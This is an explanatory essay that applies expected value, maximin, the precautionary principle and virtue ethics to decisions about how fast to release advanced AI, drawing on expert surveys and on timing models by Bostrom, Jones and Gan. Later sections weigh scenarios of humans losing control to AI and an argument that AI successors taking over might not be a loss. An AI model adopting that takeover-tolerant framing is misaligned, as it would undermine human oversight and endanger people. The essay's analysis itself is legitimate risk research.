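# Virtue ethics, expected value and precaution as guides to AI risk

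## The decision about pace and the ideas needed to judge it

Expected-value reasoning, maximin, the precautionary principle and virtue ethics are ways to decide what to do when an action could bring large benefits but also terrible harm. Philosophers, economists and lawyers developed them for older problems, from personal conduct to pollution. People now apply them to artificial intelligence, particularly to the question of pace: how quickly a company should release a powerful new AI system to the public, and when a government should slow that release.

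### Release now, release in stages, or hold back

Suppose a developer has trained a model that is clearly more capable than any it has sold. It can release the model to everyone at once, release it in stages, or hold it back for some months or for good. In a staged release, a few users get the model first, and access widens only as tests and experience allow. A government faces the same choice indirectly, because it can forbid a release, attach conditions to it or leave the company alone.

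Companies and governments have both started to use these powers. Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, and on June 12, 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models that were already out, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) mentions both events and covers one round of a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. The median expert on the panel gave a 25% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030.

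Slowing AI down delays its benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers the panel's next round, on the benefits of AI. The median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 1.65 million people in 2050 if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. Forecast life expectancy in the United States in 2100 was 85 years in the slow case and 95 in the rapid one. Many forecasters doubted that AI-discovered treatments would cut deaths much in the near term, because poverty and weak health systems keep those deaths high. The forecasts also concern a whole field over decades, so delaying one AI model by a few months would forfeit only a small fraction of the gain. But even a small fraction of a million lives a year matters, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom has built a model of when to launch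 advanced AI that accounts for such losses.

### Catastrophe, risk and deep uncertainty

A catastrophe is a harm that whole societies would struggle to absorb, but researchers who study AI define it very differently. Some mean human extinction, or a permanent loss of humanity's power over its own future. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel considered an event that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a much lower threshold of more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. A bad pandemic can kill more than a million people without coming close to causing extinction, so an estimate of "catastrophic risk" means little unless the reader knows which event the forecaster had in mind.

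Risk has an everyday sense, the chance of something bad, and a narrower sense in decision theory. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) uses "risk" only for situations in which people can list the possible outcomes and assign a probability to each, as when a certain activity kills one person in 100,000. Under Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, people can list the outcomes but cannot assign the probabilities. Under ignorance, they cannot even list the outcomes. In intermediate cases, people know only that a probability lies within a range, such as 10% to 20%.

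At the hard end of this range is deep uncertainty, where no single set of probabilities is well supported and there may be outcomes nobody has thought of. People can still produce a number if asked. Sunstein borrows an example from the social theorist Jon Elster, who said a political scientist could state a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but no one would contemplate acting on it. Parts of the AI problem look like this. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) considers AI systems that design better AI systems, which then do the same. AI companies are starting to pursue this, and Conitzer argues that people lack even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

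Sunstein observes that ignorance can turn into uncertainty, and uncertainty into ordinary risk, as information comes in, which is a reason to postpone a decision. But delay has downsides too, and regulators who want to wait because they lack information can hardly estimate those downsides without it. A developer deciding whether to spend another six months on tests faces much the same problem.

### The rules and the virtues

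The expected value of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives an example in which a steady option pays 7 in one scenario and 6 in another, while a bold option pays 15 and 5. If the first scenario has a probability of 0.99, the steady option has an expected value of 0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × 6 = 6.99, and the bold option has an expected value of 0.99 × 15 + 0.01 × 5 = 14.90. Someone who goes by expected value therefore takes the bold option. Economists often calculate expected utility, which is the same sum on a scale that may be curved so that each further gain can count for a little less. Such a curve builds in an aversion to risk.

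Maximin is the rule of choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad, whatever the probabilities. In this example, a person who follows it takes the steady option because its worst outcome is 6, which is better than the bold option's 5. The 0.99 probability makes no difference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that this choice looks absurd when the probabilities are so lopsided. It looks much less absurd if nobody knows the probabilities and the bold option's worst outcome is ruin instead of a slightly smaller payoff. Maximin also requires very little information, only the possible outcomes and their ranking from better to worse.

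The precautionary principle is a family of rules that call for protective action against a serious possible harm before anyone has proved the harm. The motive is partly that regulators often disregarded dangers, such as that of asbestos to the lungs, until a causal link was proved, when it was too late to prevent much of the damage. The rules differ in strength. Under the Rio Declaration, from a 1992 United Nations conference, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage to the environment. The Wingspread statement, which some 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Applied to AI, a rule like Rio's would let a regulator act on incomplete evidence of danger, while one like Wingspread's would require the company to make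 the case that its model is safe.

Virtue ethics is the view that right action should be understood through the character and reasons of a good person. In the Western tradition it goes back to Aristotle, and it has no numerical formula. A virtue ethicist judging a release decision would ask whether the people in charge were honest about what they did not know, whether they cut tests short to beat a rival, and what they thought they owed to the strangers who would bear the harm. Humility here is the disposition to see the limits of one's knowledge and control and to act accordingly. Courage is the disposition to fear and hope in the right measure, between cowardice and rashness.

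In virtue ethics, "prudence" translates Aristotle's *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, which is the skill of judging what a situation calls for. Most English speakers use the word differently, to describe someone who is careful, saves money and avoids taking chances. Caution is a leaning toward avoiding harm, and a situation may or may not call for it. A doctor may do well to wait for another test if a patient's symptoms are mild and puzzling, but should operate tonight if the patient has a ruptured appendix. A doctor who is cautious but not prudent may fail to tell these cases apart and keep both patients waiting.

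Some writers build directly on caution. The philosopher Per Sandin proposed a version of the precautionary principle on which one should do what a cautious agent would do in the circumstances, and nothing else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the proposal incomplete because Sandin did not specify when a cautious agent is the right model to follow. Aristotle would have said that judging this requires prudence.

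### How far apart the experts are

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a survey round on major risks between May 19 and June 10, 2026. It asked experts, superforecasters (people with very good records in forecasting tournaments) and members of the public to estimate the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe of the size described above, killing over a tenth of humanity within five years. The experts included computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy specialists. For a scenario in which progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert gave 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. For a scenario in which AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gave 1%, 5% and 10% for the same years.

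The disagreement behind the medians is very large. The best view of it comes from an older survey, conducted in 2023 among researchers who had published at leading AI venues and described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). One group of 1,321 respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Kauk (2026) calculated in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%.

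In the same survey, 68% of respondents thought good long-run outcomes from advanced AI more likely than bad ones, yet nearly half of that group put at least a 5% chance on an extremely bad outcome such as extinction, so respondents do not divide neatly into optimists and pessimists. Answers also varied oddly with small changes of wording. A separate group estimated the chance that human inability to control AI would lead to extinction or disempowerment, and 51% of them said 10% or more, against 47% for the broader question about AI advances in general. Loss of control is only one way AI could lead to these outcomes, so the narrower question should have drawn lower estimates. The gap is small and may be due to chance, but it does not suggest that respondents based their answers on a settled model of the problem.

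Estimates of extinction risk also depend on who is asked. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 exercise in which 88 superforecasters gave a median 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while AI experts gave 3%. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gathers higher figures from individual researchers who have spoken publicly. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. People who volunteer a number in public are not a representative sample, though some of them know the systems well.

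The size of the harm matters most of all. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks from AI, using a much lower bar for catastrophe. For 18 of the risks, the experts on average gave at least a 10% probability of catastrophe within five years if companies and governments carry on as usual. The average was 21.5% for dangerous capabilities, which are AI abilities that could lead to mass harm through misuse or malfunction. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave 1% or less for 2030. Much of the gap must come from the definitions, since Saeri and colleagues' threshold of a million deaths is far below the Institute's 10% of humanity, and a purely financial loss could also count. Some of it probably comes from averaging, because a few very high answers can raise the mean with little effect on the median.

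A decision-maker who asks a chatbot how likely AI is to cause human extinction will get a misleadingly tidy answer. Kauk put the extinction question from the 2023 survey to 241 language models. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. About a fifth of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters, so the models were very likely repeating an average of what people have written.

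Experts also disagree about pace. When Grace and colleagues asked which speed of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic for humanity, 35% chose a speed slower than the current one and 39% chose a faster one. Opinion may have shifted since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a newer survey of AI researchers in which more than half favored slowing or stopping frontier development. The surveys used different questions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

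This spread matters to the choice of approach because an expected-value calculation needs a probability. Two developers with the same values and the same decision rule can arrive at opposite policies if one puts the probability at 0.1% and the other at 50%. Answers that range from 0% to 70% among people in the same field are themselves a sign of deep uncertainty, which averaging them would conceal. The survey also includes probabilities so low that some theorists would allow a decision-maker to ignore them.

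The survey figures also describe AI as a whole over years or decades, but a developer has to judge one model. Working out the danger of a particular release from a 5% chance of extinction requires further assumptions about how many such releases there will be and which of them matter. The probability also depends partly on what people do. In the study by Saeri and colleagues, the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities fell to about 12% on the assumption that companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

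### The release example

A worked example with fixed numbers makes the approaches easier to compare. The numbers are invented to show how the rules work. A developer has a finished system that is either safe or dangerous, and nobody yet knows which. Let *p* be the probability that it is dangerous.

| Option | If the system is safe (probability 1 − *p*) | If the system is dangerous (probability *p*) |
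|---|---|---|
| Release now | 100 | −10,000 |
| Staged release | 90 | 0 when tests catch the danger (8 times in 10); −10,000 when they miss it (2 times in 10) |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

The units are arbitrary, so only the proportions matter. A catastrophe is 100 times as bad as a successful immediate release is good. If the system is safe, staged release is worth 10 units less than immediate release because most users have to wait. Immediate release ends in catastrophe with probability *p*. The tests in a staged release are good but fallible, so they reduce that probability to 0.2 × *p* rather than to zero. Holding the system never ends in catastrophe.

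The table depends on several simplifying assumptions. The tests never raise a false alarm about a safe system, and a dangerous system that passes them always does its full damage. The only loss from holding is the forgone benefits, which assumes that no rival launches something similar while the developer waits. Real developers have rivals, and Conitzer analyzes the decision to set off recursive self-improvement as a game in which another party is making the same choice.

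## Expected value and the case for and against delay

### Why maximize expected value

The simplest argument for maximizing expected value is that, over enough similar decisions, always picking the option with the higher expected value will almost certainly give a better total result. Suppose a regulator rules on 1,000 systems like the one in the release example, and 1% of them are dangerous. If developers release them all immediately, the 990 safe systems bring 99,000 units of benefit and the ten dangerous ones cause 100,000 units of harm, for a net loss of 1,000. If the regulator requires staged release, the safe systems bring 89,100 units of benefit, tests catch eight of the ten dangerous ones, and the other two cause 20,000 units of harm, for a net gain of 69,100.

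This argument fails when the possible loss is extinction. A company can make up for ten failed products with later successes, but after extinction there would be no later successes.

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem that applies to single decisions too. They showed that if a person's preferences among gambles meet a few conditions, the person chooses as if maximizing expected utility. The preferences must rank any two gambles and must not be circular. No outcome may be so bad that even the slightest chance of it outweighs every benefit. Anything two gambles have in common must not affect the choice between them. Suppose a developer prefers staged release to holding, then hears that a court may ban the system tomorrow whatever the developer decides. A ban would lead to the same outcome under both plans, so the developer has no reason to change the ranking.

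The theorem leaves people free to decide how bad extinction is and how much they dislike risk. Someone who thinks no benefit could justify any chance of extinction will reject the condition about slight chances. For everyone else, the method's practical appeal is that it puts the losses from waiting and from acting on one scale and weights each loss by its probability.

### Verdicts on the release example

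With *p* as the probability of danger, the three options have these expected values:

- Release now: 100 × (1 − *p*) − 10,000 × *p* = 100 − 10,100*p*
- Staged release: 90 × (1 − *p*) − 0.2 × 10,000 × *p* = 90 − 2,090*p*
- Hold: 0

Immediate release comes out best when *p* is below about 0.12%, staged release when *p* is between about 0.12% and 4.3%, and holding when *p* is above about 4.3%.

| Probability of danger | Release now | Staged release | Hold | Best option |
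|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 89.9 | 87.9 | 0 | Release now |
| 1% | −1 | 69.1 | 0 | Staged release |
| 5% | −405 | −14.5 | 0 | Hold |

Some mistakes about *p* are much worse than others. A developer who stages the release when *p* is 0.1% gives up 2 units, while one who releases immediately when *p* is 1% gives up about 70. A developer who is unsure of *p* should use the average of the possible values, weighted by their probabilities, and a small chance of a high value can account for most of that average. For someone who sees a 90% chance that *p* is 0.05% and a 10% chance that it is 2%, the average is 0.245%. Staged release is then the better choice, even though immediate release would be better at the most likely value of *p*.

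The size of the catastrophe matters as much as its probability. If it means a loss of 10 million units instead of 10,000, immediate release is best only when *p* is below about 1 in 800,000, and holding becomes best once *p* passes about 1 in 22,000. Both thresholds are about a thousand times lower than before. Two people who agree on the rule and the probability can therefore still give opposite advice if one of them thinks far more is at stake.

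### Delay when future people count

How much is at stake depends largely on whether people who do not yet exist count. An impersonal view includes everyone who might come to exist, while a person-affecting view counts only the interests of people who already exist.

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, worked out what the impersonal view implies for technological progress in general. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10¹³ stars. If a civilization could support 10 billion people around an average star, the region could hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay in settling it would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. Including minds that run on computers raises the loss to about 10²⁹ lives a second.

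Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed, even though this argument looks like an overwhelming reason to hurry. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay would last years or decades. A delay therefore loses a tiny fraction of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. Bostrom defined such a catastrophe as one that wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically limits its potential. If the future lasts a billion years, 1% of it is 10 million years. On this reasoning, lowering existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

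By the same arithmetic, a ten-year pause in AI development would be worthwhile if it lowered existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point. Whether anyone should act on such tiny probabilities is a separate problem. A pause could also raise the risk by letting a more careless developer take the lead, and the same enormous stakes would then count against pausing.

The 2003 essay also considered the person-affecting view. Extinction would take about 40 years from each living person, which is terrible but comparable to other great disasters. Faster progress might let some people alive today live extremely long lives. Bostrom concluded that someone who holds this view would have to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of dying in a catastrophe.

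### Launching when only existing people count

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, weighs the risks of developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, against the risks of delay. About 170,000 people die every day, so waiting is dangerous too. Bostrom compares the choice to that of a patient with severe heart disease who is considering risky surgery, rather than to Russian roulette, where a person can stay safe by refusing to play.

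The first model compares launching immediately with never launching. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If launching has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

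(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97%. If a successful launch added only 20 years, so that people could expect 60 more years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

The general formula allows life to get better as well as longer:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly risks of death before and after a successful launch, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. The fraction compares the value of the life people have now with the value of the life they could gain. If life became twice as good, the 97% limit would rise to 98.6% and the 33% limit to 67%.

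These limits depend heavily on the assumed medical gain. The limit would be only 20% with the ten extra years that the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected from rapid AI progress, and 2.4% with one extra year. The model also leaves out the option of launching later, which is central to most arguments about pace.

### How long to wait for more safety

Bostrom next assumes that safety research removes a fixed fraction of the risk of a failed launch each year, while people die at a rate of 2.5% (1/40) a year before launch. Waiting makes sense as long as it lowers the launch risk faster than it adds to the chance of dying beforehand.

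Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year. At first, waiting removes about 2.1 percentage points of risk a year. It also exposes people to a 2.5% yearly chance of death, which costs them a long life only in the 80% of cases where the launch would have succeeded. That loss is about 2 points a year, or 1.9 after counting the time people live through while they wait. Waiting is barely worthwhile, and after about eight months it stops being so. The exact formula for the best waiting time is

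*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *p*₀ is the initial risk and *r* is the rate of safety progress, about 0.105 when risk falls by a tenth a year. When the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, the best waiting time is zero.

Both very slow and very fast safety progress favor short waits, because people gain little by waiting when progress is slow, and most of the gain comes early when it is fast. For an initial risk of 50%, the optimal wait in the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, 9.4 years if it falls by 10%, and 1.7 years if it falls by 90%.

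*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then adds considerations one at a time. The table below shows the best delay when risk falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Assumptions | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-years count equally | None | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Future years discounted by 3% a year | None | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
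| Life after launch twice as good | None | None | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Aversion to risk | None | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting means giving less weight to a benefit the later it comes. Here it favors a longer wait, because most of the benefit of a successful launch lies centuries away, while people who die in a failed launch lose the years they were about to live. If life after launch is much better than life now, discounting can instead favor a shorter wait, because impatient people want the better life to start soon. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes an extreme case in which early gains from faster growth could outweigh even certain extinction at a later date.

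Few people would bet their life on a coin toss for the chance to double their remaining years. To reflect this aversion to risk, the model counts each additional year of life for less than the one before, which modestly lengthens the optimal delay. Even so, if the risk starts at 50% or more and falls by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still about 21%. Many readers will take this result as evidence against the model's assumptions.

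The best launch date also varies from person to person. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch. Bostrom adds that giving extra weight to the worst off, as some theories of justice do, would probably bring forward the best date for society as a whole.

### A short pause before deployment

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once a system capable enough to deploy exists, because researchers can then examine it and use it in their own work. He assumes that risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years (3.6 months), then at 25% for a year, then at 5% or 10% for five years, and at 2% after that. If such a system existed today with a 5% risk, the best pause would be 3.6 months. With a 20% risk, it would be 1.3 years. Both pauses end exactly when the assumed progress slows down, so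 their lengths largely reflect the schedule Bostrom chose.

The practical advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth," is to move quickly toward the capability and be ready to slow down before deploying it. An early pause would use up time when researchers can only study weaker systems. In some versions of the model, it is best to speed up early development to reach the productive period sooner. The best length for the final pause depends on the death rate. If other medicine had already cut mortality to the level expected after a launch, the best pause for a system available today with a 50% risk would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years.

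When a developer can test a system, the best time to launch depends on the results. In another version, the developer does not know whether the initial risk is 1%, 99% or something in between, and runs a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth. A system with a 30% risk fails such a test 30% of the time. The developer launches early after repeated passes and waits after failures. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, testing raised expected utility in all eight scenarios, though by less than 4%. In one scenario, it lengthened the average wait by a year and a half and cut the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another, it shortened the wait by two years and slightly raised the risk. Staged release in the release example works similarly, and the value of both depends on whether the developer will really stop after a bad result.

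Bostrom is wary of pauses in practice and lists many ways they could backfire. Development could move to less scrupulous countries or into military programs. Computing power could accumulate during the pause and make the eventual jump in capability more abrupt. A temporary ban could also become permanent by default. Bostrom thinks it less dangerous for the leading developer to pause by giving up some of its lead, since this requires no new enforcement agency and ends when a rival catches up. But leads now last only a few months, which leaves little room for such a pause.

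All these models take the rate of safety progress as known. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks what a regulator can promise without knowing it. The model covers the period from AI that can automate software engineering to AI that beats top experts at almost every mental task. Its numbers come from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements. In the model, the period lasts 18 months at full speed, with a 75% chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI.

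A regulator in this scenario wants to keep the danger below about 1% a month and to finish no more than 12 months late. Gan finds that no policy can achieve both unless safety research is at least 57% as productive as the forecasters' figures imply. One policy devotes all computing power to safety first and then follows the original development path. It achieves both goals at a productivity not far above this minimum. At the lowest productivity where it does so, it cuts the chance of catastrophe to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

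Gan also distinguishes the danger of having a powerful model in use, which builds up month by month, from the danger of training a stronger one, which depends on how far capabilities advance, not how fast. Slowing down without doing more safety work can therefore make matters worse, because it prolongs exposure to the first danger and leaves the second unchanged.

### Wealth, longer lives and tolerated risk

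*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) starts from income instead of life expectancy. In its first model, AI raises the growth of consumption (the value of what people use and enjoy) to 10% a year, compared with about 2% in the United States over the past 150 years. Running the AI also carries a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Jones asks how long society should keep it running.

The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a curvature parameter, γ. When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so well-being can grow without limit. When γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches a ceiling no matter how much consumption grows.

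In the model, society should run the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the yearly risk, which here is 10. Jones puts the value today at 6, because a year of American life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000. The value rises as people get richer. If γ is 1, consumption must grow 55-fold before the value reaches 10, which takes 40 years and carries a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, consumption only has to grow by 57%, so society stops after 4.5 years, having run a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the target falls to 5. Today's value already exceeds that, so society should never start, for either γ.

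A second model treats extinction as a single risk that people run when they adopt AI. The table shows the largest risk worth taking, according to Jones's calculations.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, mortality halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

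When γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk. Longer lives justify much more, because extinction and ordinary death both take away years of life. When γ is 2, halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4.9% to 29%. This explains much of the gap between Jones's cautious results and Bostrom's 97%. If only gains and losses in wealth and lifespan count, people can justify a great deal of risk when they expect AI to multiply their lifespan, but only a little when they expect it mainly to make them richer.

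Giving more weight to the distant future can raise or lower the acceptable risk from AI. Jones finds that if AI has no effect on mortality, the acceptable risk falls toward zero as the discount rate approaches zero, because more of a long future is at stake. If AI halves mortality, the acceptable risk can rise above 90%, because future people would live longer too.

### Spending on safety

Someone willing to accept a risk may still be willing to pay a lot to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will be developed anyway and asks how much of its income a country should spend on making it safer. US agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

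Jones then allows for spending that only partly works. In the main case, the extinction risk over the coming decade is 1%. Unlimited spending could remove only half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. For comparison, he notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

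These figures give no weight to future generations. Counting one future generation as large as the present population raises the best amount to spend to 29.5% of GDP. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, and the best amount averaged 8.1%. In a third of the simulations it was zero, typically because the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. Nobody has measured how well such spending works, so the average depends on the range of values Jones considered plausible.

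A developer that delays for a few months gives up revenue in exchange for safety. On these figures, a 1% risk could be worth taking if the alternative were never having the technology, but far too high to take immediately if a modest delay would lower it.

### Objections to counting only years of life

In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström agrees that people should weigh the benefits of AI against the dangers, but objects that Bostrom's calculations cover the well-being of people alive today and mostly ignore their other preferences. Bostrom does discuss concern for friends and relatives, and argues that young people's care for the old roughly cancels out old people's care for the young. But this covers only concern for the living, and many people alive today, including Häggström, also care about future generations.

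Häggström suspects, though not from survey data, that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000. If that is right, anyone who launched the AI anyway would be overriding people's wishes for their own supposed good. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before any launch. This demand is part of the wider question of who may impose risks on whom.

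The last complaint is about responsibility. Bostrom leaves the impersonal view for future work and says that his analysis does not support any particular policy. Häggström replies that researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, especially when the heads of AI companies may use that work to justify racing ahead.

The paper can reasonably be defended on this last point, because philosophers often work out what a single view implies, and the 2003 essay did the same for the impersonal view. The paper's online version also opens with a warning against fixating on the numbers. The complaint about preferences is harder to answer, because it holds within a person-affecting view. If living people want humanity to continue after them, they would lose more than their remaining years to extinction, and the 97% limit is too high by their own standards.

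A further difficulty is that Bostrom, in a footnote, allows the risk to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A launch that was certain to kill 96% of people and give the survivors 1,400 years each would then pass the test, since 0.04 × 1,400 is 56, which is more than 40. Jones acknowledges a related limitation in the models, which treat the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, although many people think the two are very different.

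### AI successors and the impersonal case

Some utilitarians criticize the impersonal case for delay. An asteroid that destroyed all complex life would leave nobody to settle the galaxies, but AI systems that killed or displaced humanity might settle them instead. Utilitarians give equal weight to everyone's well-being, so if those systems had well-being, their lives would count too. Bostrom's 2003 definition refers to Earth-originating intelligent life, which could include AI. These critics say the usual argument for delay treats an AI takeover as equivalent to the asteroid. It therefore assumes that a human future matters for its own sake, which they say utilitarianism doesn't support.

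The critics accept that human extinction would be terrible for the people it killed. But if the distant future would be about as good whether or not humans went extinct, the case for delay depends mainly on how it affects people alive now. Suppose a ten-year pause cut the extinction risk from 2% to 1%. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people, or 7.5% of the world's population, would die during the pause. If AI could have saved most of them, the pause would harm living people more than it helped them. But it is a very strong assumption that AI could save that many, given forecasters' doubts about AI-discovered treatments.

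One answer from utilitarians who favor delay is that nobody knows whether future AI systems will be conscious, and a modest doubt is enough to restore most of the argument. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a future run by AI would be worthless and a 90% chance that it would be as good as a human one. Lowering the risk of a takeover by one percentage point would then be worth a million years of delay, a tenth of the original 10 million.

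The critics can reply that an AI civilization might also turn out better than a human one, and that the two possibilities could cancel out. They would then need some reason to think the two are about equally likely. Humans at least know that they can be happy and that many of them care about the happiness of others. An AI system with some unrelated goal would have no particular reason to fill the galaxies with happy beings, though systems trained on human writing may share more human values than this suggests.

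Even someone who considers the two equally likely has a utilitarian reason to wait. People could use the time to find out whether AI systems have well-being and what kind of future they would create. If the answer was encouraging, people could still hand the future over to them, but if it was discouraging and AI systems had already taken over, people could not reverse the takeover. On the 2003 figures, the value lost by spending a few decades on this question would be tiny compared with the value of getting it right.

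Other supporters of delay accept the charge. They want humanity to continue and do not claim to derive this from utilitarianism. They can include humanity's survival in an expected-value calculation as they would any other value.

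## Maximin and the worst case

Maximin does without the disputed probability of catastrophe that an expected-value calculation needs. Let *w*(*c*, *s*) be the value of choosing option *c* when the true state of the world is *s*. The rule of picking the option with the least bad worst outcome is then:

choose *c* to maximize [the minimum over all *s* of *w*(*c*, *s*)]

The statistician Abraham Wald studied the rule in 1950, according to *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

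### Why a guaranteed floor can matter most

Sunstein quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With one option, you either get $100 or get shot. With the other, you get either $50 or a slap on the wrist. You might choose the first option if you know that the chance of being shot is one in ten million, but if you have no idea what the chance is, an extra $50 is a poor reason to risk it.

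Maximin often leads to bad choices, as its defenders admit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* discusses a choice between a lottery ticket that pays 0 or 100 and one that pays 0.01 or 1. Maximin favors the second ticket, which is normally a foolish choice. But if you will die unless you receive at least 0.01, only the second ticket guarantees your survival. The case for maximin is strongest in situations like this, where one outcome is intolerable and nobody can say how likely it is.

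### Rawls's and Gardiner's conditions

The political philosopher John Rawls used maximin for one very unusual choice. Rawls imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what place they would have in it. They choose once, for good. Rawls thought maximin reasonable when three conditions hold:

- People have little or no basis for estimating probabilities.
- They care little about what they could gain above the floor that maximin guarantees.
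- The other options have outcomes they could hardly accept.

Rawls later wrote that the condition about probabilities plays only a minor role in the argument. This suggests that someone with a rough idea of the odds of different AI outcomes could still have good reason to guard against the worst one.

In 2006 Gardiner turned these conditions into a version of the precautionary principle and added that the threat must be realistic. Gardiner thought this principle matched people's intuitions about standard cases such as climate change. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes this and argues that a few safety practices from navigation match those intuitions better.

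AI in general comes close to meeting the condition about probabilities. Sunstein asks whether the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%, and doubts that anyone has grounds for an answer. A single release can be different, because a developer who has tested a model and watched similar ones in use for a year knows something about the danger, though perhaps not enough to give a precise figure.

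It is much harder to argue that people care little about the gains. Holding AI back preserves the world as it is, and someone with a fatal illness will care a great deal about a possible cure. Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would also eliminate extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. The condition is more plausible for a pause of a few months, or if the gains are mainly financial. In Jones's model, even infinite consumption justified only about a 7% risk when γ was 2.

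On another reading of this condition, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Aldred, some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. Someone could then care a great deal about cures and still refuse to risk extinction for them. But they would have to reject von Neumann and Morgenstern's condition about slight chances, and refuse even a one-in-a-trillion risk of extinction if a safe alternative existed.

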